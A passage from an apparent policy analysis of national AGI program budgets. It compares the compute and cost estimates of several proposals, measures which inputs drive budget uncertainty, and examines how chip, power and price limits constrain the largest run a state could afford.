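The implied training runs are generous estimates for all the programs, because they assume that each program puts all its chips on one run, which companies don't do. At the end of 2025, a leading company could probably devote about 200,000 H100-equivalents to its largest run, while OpenAI was using about 1.74 million in total. About half of those were for research and development, so a run of that size would have taken less than a quarter of OpenAI's research compute. If the programs divided their chips the same way, their largest runs would be roughly 8e26 FLOP for the European laboratory, 6e27 for the coalition and 1.4e28 for the US project. The European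 laboratory would also have to share its chips among 3 to 10 research programs, and it might spread them over as many as five campuses. One campus with 40,000 superchips could perform about 7e26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Grok 4 took.

### Where the rest of the money goes

Juijn and colleagues and Leicht both itemize their totals.

| Item | CERN for AI, 3 years | Middle-power coalition, 4 years |
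|---|---|---|
| Chips, networking and data centers | €24.5 billion | $275–300 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | $65 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | €1.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion | not listed |
| Compute to use before the data centers open | none | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | none | $25 billion |
| Access to American AI agents | none | $3 billion |
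| Payments to limit political opposition | none | $80 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | $486–511 billion |

The European hardware line consists of €13 billion for the superchips, at €65,000 each, €5 billion for the connections between them and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment. Juijn and colleagues state most of their assumptions, so a reader can check their sums. Their estimate of €1.5 billion for electricity over three years doesn't match the assumptions behind it. They assume that the computing equipment needs 470 megawatts, that cooling and other overhead add 25%, that the equipment runs at 80% of capacity, and that electricity costs €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about €0.9 billion. The error is easy to correct and amounts to 2% of the total.

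Leicht's smaller figures need more correcting, though the corrections change the $500 billion total very little. He budgets $3 billion for electricity, but at the European price, 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centers would use $3.4 billion to $4 billion of electricity a year. Even if the data centers open gradually, $3 billion is probably too little for a four-year program. He also budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at $5 million to $8 million each a year, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over the four years.

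The two budgets really part company over people. Both plan for about 3,000 staff. Juijn and colleagues allow €500,000 a year for each, and Leicht's total works out to more than $5 million. He assumes that the project must hire much of its staff away from American companies, pay in cash what those companies pay in shares, and compensate each recruit for the shares left behind. He considers such hiring a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage, because researchers bring their old employers' methods with them. If it works, the $65 billion buys years of other people's experiments as well as labor. (The European laboratory would need fewer of those secrets, since it is supposed to be working on something else.)

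The $80 billion for political protection is more than twice the whole European budget and has no counterpart in the other three estimates. Leicht wants it for subsidized electricity, payments to regions that host data centers and "AI dividends" for people whom the project harms. He calls it effectively "a package of bribes". None of it buys compute, but if a member government left halfway through, the program might be unable to use the compute it had already bought.

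With all these items included, the coalition would pay about $19 billion per 1e27 FLOP, compared with $10 billion for the European laboratory and $12 billion for the US project. Leicht also assumes the coalition would pay $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip, above the going rate of about $79,000, because it has little experience building data centers and would be entering a crowded market.

### Where the compute figures come from

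A reader can test whether a program's compute figure came from an estimate of what AGI requires by asking whether its budget would change if new evidence raised the best estimate from 1e28 to 1e29 FLOP.

Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips for the European laboratory by looking at what others had ordered. They note that OpenAI and xAI were due to have campuses with 100,000 GB200s by 2025, and that Google had ordered at least 400,000. They also argue that the laboratory needs a great deal of compute whatever methods it tries, since AI models of many designs have improved with scale, but that argument supports 100,000 superchips or a million about as well as 200,000.

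Leicht's number wouldn't change either. His "best guess" is that the coalition needs as much compute as one major American lab has scheduled. He allows for experiments, post-training and the project's own coding agents as well as the final run, but doesn't estimate the compute for any of them, so his figure of 3 million chips rests entirely on the comparison with an American lab. He warns that "my numbers might be off by a lot" but expects them to be within the right order of magnitude.

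Berg and Ho's budget depends on what the US spent on Apollo, which no discovery about AI can alter.

Aschenbrenner comes closest to an exception. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he writes that AGI will probably need only a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less. His trillion-dollar cluster is for training and running superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, or for AGI "if AGI is harder than expected". A higher requirement would therefore move AGI to a later and more expensive cluster in his forecast. But he gets the trillion-dollar figure by extending to 2030 the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, which had been about tenfold every two years. A lower requirement, such as $50 billion, would not change that figure.

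The two competitor-matched budgets reflect AGI's compute requirement at most indirectly, through the leading companies' orders. These companies want to build AGI and probably know more than anyone about the returns to scaling, so their orders partly reflect what they know. But their orders also depend on demand from existing users, how much money investors will lend them, and how many chips they can get. OpenAI, for example, uses about half its compute to serve around a billion users. A government that copies a company's total cannot tell how much of it reflects a judgment about AGI.

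None of the estimates includes a compute requirement, so none can give the chance that the money would be enough. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1e27 and 1e30 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. The European laboratory's implied run would then have an 18% chance of being large enough, the coalition's 47%, the US project's 59% and the trillion-dollar cluster's 84%. These odds assume today's algorithms and every chip on one run, and they leave out the possibility that the requirement is above 1e30 or that something other than compute is missing. Less generous assumptions would lower them. Still, a finance minister could do more with "$500 billion for slightly less than an even chance" than with "$500 billion to keep up with one American lab", and once somebody is willing to state a range, calculating the chance takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

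### How the targets have aged

Aschenbrenner's forecast is now old enough to check against real data centers. The left side of the table gives his figures for the largest training cluster, and the right side gives the largest single sites since the forecast.

| Year | H100-equivalents, forecast | Cost, forecast | Power, forecast | Largest site, H100-equivalents | Largest site, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
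| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 (Colossus 1) | |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 1.04 GW (New Carlisle) |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 5.1 million planned (Stargate New Mexico) | 2.3 GW planned (Fairwater Wisconsin) |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | | |

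His forecasts have been very accurate so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about elevenfold every two years, and he forecast tenfold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Anthropic uses in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts in November, almost exactly the gigawatt he forecast. His cost forecast is also about right. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that a typical AI data center costs $29 billion per gigawatt, and a later estimate is $38 billion.

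His figures for 2028 look too high. The largest known plan is for an OpenAI site, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year, about half of what he forecast. Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, so a bigger one could still appear, but there isn't much time left to build it.

The gap is wider for power, with 2.3 gigawatts planned against 10 forecast. Aschenbrenner was too pessimistic about chip efficiency. He assumed about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent through 2030, and the New Mexico site should need about a third of that. At that site's efficiency, 100 million H100-equivalents would need around 40 gigawatts with cooling, rather than 100. At $29 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion, so his trillion-dollar cost estimate has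 held up better than his power estimate.

The "$1T+" in Aschenbrenner's table is imprecise, and he calls the numbers "very rough". A cluster 10,000 times the size of the one that trained GPT-4, which cost $500 million in 2022, would cost $5 trillion at the same price. Aschenbrenner expects chips to give about 35% more computation per dollar each year, which would lower the cost to about $450 billion over eight years. He also expects data centers to become more expensive because companies will have to build new power plants for them. The "$1T+" therefore includes either a large allowance for that expense or a lot of rounding.

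Industry-wide spending has exceeded his forecast. He predicted about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that annual capital spending would approach $1 trillion.

Because of that growth, the two budgets meant to match a competitor now look too small. The European laboratory's million H100-equivalents would have been close to what some leading AI companies were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab was then using about 1 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and OpenAI 1.74 million. With no customers to serve, the laboratory could have had slightly more compute for research than OpenAI did. But OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026. If OpenAI did so and still gives half of it to research, the laboratory would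 have less than a third as much compute as OpenAI's researchers in 2026, the year in which Juijn and colleagues meant it to be competitive.

Leicht's target of 3 million chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts and arrive over four years, was outdated almost as soon as he set it. A month before he published, Epoch AI reported forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and that OpenAI itself expected to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Leicht knows that the labs will keep adding to their plans, and says the project would need "at least" 3 million chips. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded that June, he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would already put it at about $600 billion.

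### Whether to match a competitor

The best argument for competitor matching is that competitors' compute is easier to estimate than the compute AGI requires. Analysts can count cooling units in satellite photographs and read building permits and company accounts. Epoch AI reports that its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Its estimate of OpenAI's total compute has a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, and even its much less precise estimate for Google DeepMind ranges only from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Serious estimates of what AGI requires, by contrast, differ by a factor of a thousand. An official who has to defend a number before a parliamentary committee therefore has good reason to prefer one based on competitors' compute.

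Setting a budget to match competitors also suits some purposes better than setting it to meet an estimated requirement. Leicht's coalition wants to avoid depending on a country that has better AI and might cut off access. It can do that without knowing the requirement, as long as it keeps level with the American companies. If AGI takes 1e28 FLOP, the coalition gets there at about the same time as the companies do. If AGI takes 1e30, the companies won't have it for some time, and the coalition is no more dependent than before. The same applies to a government whose stated aim is "leadership", as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's was.

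Juijn and colleagues add that researchers go where the compute is, so a program with much less of it than the companies have will struggle to hire people who could use it well. They also say that if the program fails, the government can rent its chips to companies and universities and recover part of the money.

A government that wants to match a competitor must first decide which measure of the competitor's compute to match. Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its AI lab used only about a third as many, because the company also rents out chips and runs services such as advertising on them. The largest single training run uses fewer still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projects that, if past trends hold, the largest run of late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a third of what Leicht's coalition would buy.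 Any of these measures could count as "what the leading company has", but matching the largest would cost several times as much as matching the smallest. Photographs of data centers don't help much with the choice, because they show a building's size but not what its chips are working on.

Having the compute doesn't guarantee results. SpaceX's AI division built some of the largest data centers in the world, and by 2026 it was renting one of them, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Leicht cites this and Meta's troubles as evidence of how hard it is to compete, even for companies near the front. Petropoulos and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did well with comparatively few chips. They argue that nobody should assume "the player with the deepest pockets" will win. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a budget whose size was based on what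 wealthy companies had ordered.

Juijn and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly imitate one another's strategies, so if one is wrong, the rest probably are too. The same may be true of their spending. If several companies and one or two governments base their budgets on each other's, the total can rise for years without anyone learning anything new about AGI. A program with a requirement of 1e29 FLOP can do the run, see whether it worked, and then close or reconsider, but a program that exists to keep up has to keep spending for as long as its competitor does.

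These costs are worth bearing for a government that mainly fears falling behind, and Leicht's estimate is a fair first attempt at calculating them. They are harder to justify for a program meant to build AGI. If AGI requires 1e30 FLOP, his coalition would spend $500 billion to match an American lab and still fall short of the requirement by a factor of almost 40.

The two approaches also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a treasury should wait. If the program has to match a rival's spending, a six-month delay adds $100 billion to the price on Leicht's figures. If it has to reach a fixed level of capability, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same delay cuts the compute it needs by about 40%.

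## Measuring which input moves the total

A requirement-based budget multiplies several uncertain inputs, and an office with a few analysts can't study them all equally well. The main ones are the compute requirement, the choice between renting and buying chips, the price of a chip-hour, utilisation, and the research multiplier (the ratio of all research compute to the final run). A short calculation shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the total.

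Because the inputs multiply, their ranges are best measured in factors. The base-10 logarithm of a range counts its factors of ten: 3 for a thousandfold range, 1 for a tenfold range and 0.3 for a twofold one. Taking logarithms also turns multiplication into addition, and there is a simple rule for adding uncertain quantities. If they are independent, their variances add up. Variance is a standard measure of spread, and it grows with the square of a range's width, so:

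an input's share of the uncertainty = (log of its range)² ÷ the sum of (log of range)² over all inputs

If one input has a hundredfold range and another has a tenfold range, the base-10 logarithms of the ranges are 2 and 1, and their squares are 4 and 1. The input with the wider range therefore accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of the uncertainty.

The next table does the same for the five inputs. The ranges come from the earlier price calculations, including those Denain and Wu used for utilisation and chip-hours.

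| Input | Low to high | Range | Log of range | Square | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 1e27 to 1e30 FLOP | 1,000x | 3.00 | 9.00 | 93% |
| Renting or buying | $1.6 billion to $6 billion per 1e27 FLOP | 4x | 0.60 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Research multiplier | 4.4 to 10.4 | 2.4x | 0.37 | 0.14 | 1% |
| Utilisation | 15% to 35% | 2.3x | 0.37 | 0.14 | 1% |
| Price of a chip-hour | $1.50 to $3 | 2x | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1% |

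The squares add up to 9.73. The square root of that is 3.12, which corresponds to an overall range of about 1,300x. The range would shrink to about 7x if the office learned only the requirement exactly, but to 1,000x if it learned only the last four inputs exactly.

The table omits staff, energy and the chipmaker's profit margin. Even if uncertainty about each of them could double the cost of the whole program, each would add 0.09 to the sum of squares, and the requirement's share would fall from 93% to 90%. The real effect is probably smaller. In Leicht's budget for a middle-power coalition, staff make up about 13% of the total and electricity less than 3%, and the price of a chip-hour already includes the chipmaker's margin.

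Pay can matter more in a small program, which has fewer chips per employee. If the proposed European laboratory paid its 3,000 people at the coalition's rate, which is about ten times as much per person, its total would rise from €31.5 billion to about €72 billion.

### When the requirement has a narrower range

The 93% depends on the thousandfold range. The table below keeps the other four ranges the same and narrows only the requirement.

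| Range of the requirement | Requirement | Renting or buying | Research multiplier | Utilisation | Chip-hour price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000x | 93% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100x | 85% | 8% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 10x | 58% | 21% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 3x | 24% | 38% | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| Known exactly | 0% | 50% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

The compute requirement accounts for more than half of the uncertainty in the total budget as long as its range is wider than about 7x, and it remains the largest single source of uncertainty down to 4x. It therefore dominates for a program whose planners would accept anything from 1e27 to 1e30 FLOP, but not for one whose planners have narrowed the requirement to a 3x range.

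They are also wrong about any program that has settled on its next run. If the government has decided to train a model with 1e28 FLOP, AGI's compute requirement still determines whether the run produces AGI, but it no longer affects what the run costs. A legislature voting on that one run should spend its time on contracts and engineering plans.

Half of the remaining uncertainty is also within the government's control, because it comes from the choice between renting and buying. Once the government decides to rent, the overall range falls from about 7x to 4x. The research multiplier and utilisation then each account for a little over a third of the uncertainty, and the price of a chip-hour accounts for a quarter.

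A run that consists mostly of reinforcement learning is harder to price. In their simulations, Denain and Wu put utilisation for such training at 1% to 10%. Utilisation would then account for about 81% of the uncertainty in the cost of a rented run of known size. Measuring utilisation in a trial run on the program's own chips would improve the budget estimate much more than further work on the price of a chip-hour.

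### What published models have found

Several research groups have tested which inputs matter most in their AI forecasts. They mostly measured how the inputs changed the forecast dates, and none measured how they changed the cost of a national program.

Davidson's takeoff model, in his report for Open Philanthropy, comes closest to ranking the compute requirement for AGI against other inputs. He moved each input from a conservative value to an aggressive one, holding the rest fixed, to see how it changed the number of years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The compute requirement mattered most, followed by the gap in effective compute between those two levels, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents the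 computer version of the model, calls this "a superficial sensitivity analysis". Changing one input at a time is quick, but it misses cases where two inputs matter only in combination.

Davidson also ran the whole model with lower requirements. Reducing the median from about 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. In the model, spending grows exponentially, as do improvements in chips and algorithms, so a 100,000-fold change in required compute moves the date by only nine years. A government that had to do the training run this year couldn't wait for that growth, so its cost would change by the full factor of 100,000.

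The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI could take over all of a leading company's coding. The project bases some of the model's inputs on data and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one of the 33 inputs can move the date from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether each doubling of the time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete) comes more easily than the last. When one of the project's forecasters made a milder change, assuming steady doublings instead of accelerating ones, his date became five years later, 2034.

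The model uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute automated coding requires, so the input that moves the date by 21 years largely represents the compute requirement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried two other ways of setting that requirement, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them and acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased" toward their existing views.

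METR built its own model with only eight inputs. Its output is the year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development, and the median is 2032. Two inputs delay that date the most. One is how quickly software improvements become harder to find. The other, which METR calls automation slowness, is how much more effective compute each further step of automation takes. METR allows slowness to range from 1.5 to 4.2, and its formula for the share of tasks automated implies that:

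growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% automation = 99^slowness

Raising slowness from 1.5 to 4.2 raises the required growth in effective compute from about 1,000-fold to about 240 million-fold. Yet METR finds that slowness alone pushes the forecast date into 2036 only if it exceeds 3.6. Better algorithms would supply much of the growth, so the effect on a hardware bill would be smaller than the growth figures suggest. Still, anyone who looked only at the forecast dates would greatly underestimate how much slowness matters to a budget.

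*GATE* has outputs closer to a finance ministry's concerns, including economic growth and AI investment. It lists training compute requirements among its highly uncertain inputs and notes that one could test the results across plausible ranges, but it doesn't rank the inputs by their effect on spending. In the basic version, a hypothetical planner knows exactly how much compute automation takes and chooses the investment that is best for consumers. Epoch AI reports that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025. An optional setting makes the planner unsure whether automation will continue to 100% or stall on the way. This can lead to lower or later investment, whereas greater uncertainty in a requirement-based budget widens the range of possible bills.

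### Linked inputs and guessed ranges

The formula treats the inputs as independent, but several clearly aren't. For example, a very large order would raise the price of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, while a run of 1e29 FLOP in 100 days needs 33 million. Suppose the price of a chip-hour rises by half with every tenfold increase in run size. A thousandfold range in compute then becomes a 3,400-fold range in cost, and the requirement's share rises from 93% to 94%. This link makes the total more uncertain but doesn't change which input matters most.

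Other links between inputs narrow the range of the total. A program that spends more on experiments may find better algorithms, which lower the requirement. If the correlation between the research multiplier and the requirement were −0.5, the overall range would shrink from about 1,300x to 860x. Buying chips has a similar effect, because it lowers the multiplier. When inputs are linked, they share part of the uncertainty, so it can't be cleanly divided into a percentage for each.

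The usual remedy is to simulate the program thousands of times with the links between inputs built in. Davidson ran his model 10,000 times this way. One link he included was that a lower requirement makes it easier for investment to grow quickly, since investment starts from a lower base. He later thought he had made the correlations too strong, which exaggerated the extreme outcomes. So a simulation needs guesses about the links as well as each input's range.

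The ranges are judgments, and they aren't all defined the same way. Denain and Wu treat 15% and 35% as the 10th and 90th percentiles for utilisation, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside them. If 1e27 and 1e30 are instead hard limits on the requirement, with equal odds for every factor of ten between them, the requirement has less variance than it would if they were 10th and 90th percentiles. Treating the other four ranges as 10th to 90th percentiles then lowers the requirement's share of the uncertainty from 93% to 87%. If the requirement's range is only tenfold, its share falls from 58% to 43%, which is less than half. An office should ask for the same percentiles for every input before comparing them.

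New evidence can also move a range quickly. Lifland and colleagues got their February 2027 median for a superhuman AI researcher from METR's estimate, but also requiring the model to match a slower pace in May 2026 pushed the forecast later again. Analysts who rely on a share calculated from last year's ranges could easily work on the wrong input.

The ranking is still more reliable than the percentages. The compute requirement remains the largest source of uncertainty unless another input's range is much wider than assumed or the requirement's own range is less than about 4x. Few people who have tried to estimate the requirement would claim to know it that precisely.

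### Mean and median cost

These shares describe uncertainty in factors of ten, but a treasury pays in dollars. If the requirement is equally likely to be 1e27, 1e28, 1e29 or 1e30 FLOP, the mean cost of the final run is about $444 billion. The median lies somewhere between the middle two cases, which cost $16 billion and $160 billion, so the mean is almost three times the top of that range. It is also an odd amount to budget, because $160 billion would cover the same three cases. A $444 billion budget would leave at least $284 billion unspent in those cases and fall almost $1.2 trillion short in the fourth.

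The mean also depends heavily on the case that planners know least about. If they lower the chance of 1e30 from 25% to 5% and share the difference equally among the other cases, the mean falls to $136 billion. If they keep the original four cases equally likely but add a 5% chance that the requirement is 1e31, the mean rises to $1.2 trillion. The median is no higher than $160 billion in either version. Two experts who disagree only about whether to add that 5% chance could therefore give a minister estimates of the mean that differ by a factor of almost three.

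The same thing happens with a smooth distribution. If costs follow a bell curve on a log scale, then:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the cost's natural logarithm. If 1e27 and 1e30 are the 10th and 90th percentiles, the median cost is about $51 billion and the mean is about $1.9 trillion, or 38 times as much. With a tenfold range the mean is only 1.5 times the median, and with a threefold range it is 1.1 times. The choice between mean and median therefore matters a great deal while the requirement is uncertain and very little once planners have narrowed it down.

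The mean is the right figure for a government that would pay whatever AGI turned out to cost, but few governments would. A government that would never approve a $1.6 trillion run has little use for an average that consists mostly of that run's price. It needs to know the cost of the largest run it would approve and how likely that run is to be enough.

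## How much compute a state could buy

A run of 1e31 FLOP costs $16 trillion at the standard rate, more than half of what the US economy produces in a year. No legislature would approve that, and even if one did, the government couldn't spend the money, because chipmakers won't produce enough chips in time. The price table's figures for requirements that high are therefore hypothetical. The largest run a government could do before 2030 depends on how much money it can raise, how many chips and how much electricity it can get, and how much its own order raises the price.

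### What the historical shares buy

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, and NASA as a whole cost 0.8% in Apollo's peak year. Those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. The table applies them to an economy of $2 trillion, roughly the size of Canada's or South Korea's, and to the EU's, at about $20 trillion. The last column assumes three years of spending at the peak rate and a research multiplier of 10 to 4.

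| Economy | Share of GDP | Money per year | One year's money, all on one run | Final run of a three-year program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized state | 0.4% | $8 billion | 5e27 FLOP | 1.5e27 to 3.8e27 FLOP |
| Mid-sized state | 0.8% | $16 billion | 1e28 | 3e27 to 7.5e27 |
| EU | 0.4% | $80 billion | 5e28 | 1.5e28 to 3.8e28 |
| EU | 0.8% | $160 billion | 1e29 | 3e28 to 7.5e28 |
| United States | 0.4% | $122 billion | 7.6e28 | 2.3e28 to 5.7e28 |
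| United States | 0.8% | $244 billion | 1.5e29 | 4.6e28 to 1.1e29 |

The US economy is about 15 times the size of the mid-sized one, so the same share of GDP buys a training run about 15 times as large. Going from the Manhattan share to the Apollo share doubles that. Together, these differences in national wealth and political will amount to a factor of about 30, while the compute requirement is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. A run of 1e30 FLOP would take the US more than six years of Apollo-scale spending, even if it spent nothing on experiments.

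The EU figures in the table also depend on the EU being able to raise the money. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that Europe has the economic capacity for a much larger AI effort but no agreed way to pay for one. All member states must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget and revenue system, a new round of common borrowing would probably end up in court, and repayments on the pandemic recovery fund begin in 2028. Brookings thinks the most plausible European and national instruments can provide tens of billions, while EU spending in the table is $240 billion to $480 billion over three years.

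### The limits forecast in 2024

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, estimated that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if money were no obstacle, with power likely to run short first and chips next.

| Bottleneck | Expected supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
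| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | does not depend on supply | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Latency, the delay built into each training step, limits how many batches of data a run of fixed length can process, because the chips must combine their corrections to the model after each batch before starting the next. Spreading the work across distant sites adds to the delay. In the study's example, sites on an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber need about 110 milliseconds to exchange each update, which leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would still allow a run of about 6e31 FLOP, so distance alone would not prevent a run of any size that a government might consider.

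The chip and power limits are less firm for a state than for a company. The study assumed that one company would get only 10% to 40% of the chip supply, and that utilities would build no more than they already planned. A government could take a larger share and order new power plants, although the study estimated that this would take three to five years of planning. In an extreme case, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, would use all its advanced production lines for AI chips from 2024 to 2030, which would support training runs of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. A program that started in 2027 would have about half as many years of production.

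So far, the buildout has been faster than forecast. The study projected that US AI data centers would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030, with about 10 going to the best-supplied company. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The study also calculated that a 2e29 FLOP training run would take about 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world would need about 100 million for one company to have that many. Epoch AI later counted about 20 million sold in total by the end of 2025, three times the total a year before. If the stock keeps tripling each year, it will pass 100 million in 2027.

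The tripling may not continue. Annual investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion. Once the leading companies are using most of the world's supply, that investment would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The companies are ahead of the forecast so far, which is good evidence that 2e29 is reachable by 2030 but weak evidence that 1e30 is.

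### Whether 27 million chips need 7.4 gigawatts

Berg and Ho concluded that the US could reach 2e29 by the end of 2027, and that power would not stop it. They estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They assumed 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, which is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and added 10% for cooling and other overhead. They also assumed that newer chips would be 40% more efficient each year. Those assumptions imply about 18.5 gigawatts. Berg and Ho then multiplied by the run's utilisation of 0.4:

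18.5 GW × 0.4 = 7.4 GW

The last step is probably a mistake. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed draws more than 40% of its peak power, because it still uses electricity while it moves data or waits for other chips. So do the memory, the network and the cooling. There is no reason to expect low utilisation to reduce the electricity bill by the same proportion as it reduces the work done.

The best argument for some reduction is that data centers consume on average only 40% to 50% of their rated capacity, according to experts who spoke to Epoch AI for its 2024 study. But that average includes ordinary data centers with idle servers, while a training run keeps its chips busy day and night. The power supply also has to cover the peak. Epoch AI made no deduction for utilisation in the study, and allowed 1,700 watts for each of the 16,000 H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3.1, or 27 megawatts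 in total.

Comparisons with real sites also favor 18.5 gigawatts over 7.4. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the power and the chips' specifications, so the 1.1 kilowatts isn't a measurement of actual power use. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 30 gigawatts. OpenAI's planned New Mexico site should need only about 0.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2028, including cooling, which would bring the total to 11 gigawatts. The 18.5 figure falls between these two totals, while 7.4 is below both.

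The project would still be affordable at the corrected figure. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of gas-fired plants at about $8 billion, so 18.5 would cost about $20 billion, less than 3% of their $732 billion. The difficulty is building it by 2027. They noted that the US already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas generation that year, enough for 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. Gas plants can be built in under two years, but Epoch AI's study found that new generators waited an average of five years for a grid connection and that transmission lines took about ten. Epoch AI also thought that local power would be unlikely to support more than 10 gigawatts in one place. The project would therefore have to spread its chips over about eight sites as big as the largest now planned, and it would probably finish after 2027.

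### What a large order does to the price

The $1.60 rate is based on the assumption that the government's order is too small to affect anyone else. That is reasonable for a mid-sized state spending $16 billion a year in a market of about $1 trillion, but wrong for the US spending at Apollo's share.

Suppose that chipmakers can't increase production within the year, and that the other buyers stick to their budgets of $1 trillion and accept fewer chips if prices rise. The government's $244 billion then competes for the same chips:

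government's share of the chips = 244 ÷ (1,000 + 244) ≈ 20%

At the old price, the government would have received 24% of the chips. Because the price has risen by 24%, it gets a fifth fewer than it budgeted for. If the other buyers cut their purchases by only half a percent for each 1% rise in price, the price rises by 45% and the government's share falls to 17%. Even with the smaller price rise, the other buyers spend as much as before and get a fifth fewer chips. That loss doesn't appear in the program's budget, and many of these buyers are the American companies whose lead the program is supposed to protect.

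Under the formula, the top of the range also has no price, because the government's share of chip output approaches 100% as it spends more but can't exceed it. If the world's stock of AI chips triples again in 2026, from 20 million to 60 million H100-equivalents, the year's output is 40 million. A government that bought all of them could do a run of about 1.2e29 FLOP in 100 days. With 8-bit training and a nine-month run, it could reach about 6.5e29, so no budget could buy 1e30 FLOP from that year's production.

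Chip supply does respond to demand over several years. Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processors. A government that placed firm orders three years ahead would give manufacturers a reason to build more, and would raise prices less than one that needed everything at once. But much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, so a national program would also make phones and laptops more expensive.

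H100 rental prices are already higher than the standard $1.60 rate assumes. That rate is based on a price of $2 an hour, but EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. At $2.74, a year of spending at Apollo's share buys 1.1e29 FLOP instead of 1.5e29. If the government's own order raises the price another 24%, the same spending buys about 9e28.

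The shortage may have started to ease, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the last weeks of 2026, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers see startups trying to get rid of capacity. The usual measures of demand, AI token prices and chip rents, moved in opposite directions over the year, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). A mid-sized state might find a bargain, but a state placing a $244 billion order would use up any plausible surplus and still have to outbid the companies for the rest.

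### Taking over private compute

A government with enough legal power could avoid the bidding by taking over chips that companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that putting US compute under one organization would make the largest run four to five times as big without new chips, if the run's share of total compute stayed the same. That would raise the late-2026 figure of 1.3e27 FLOP to between 5e27 and 6.5e27.

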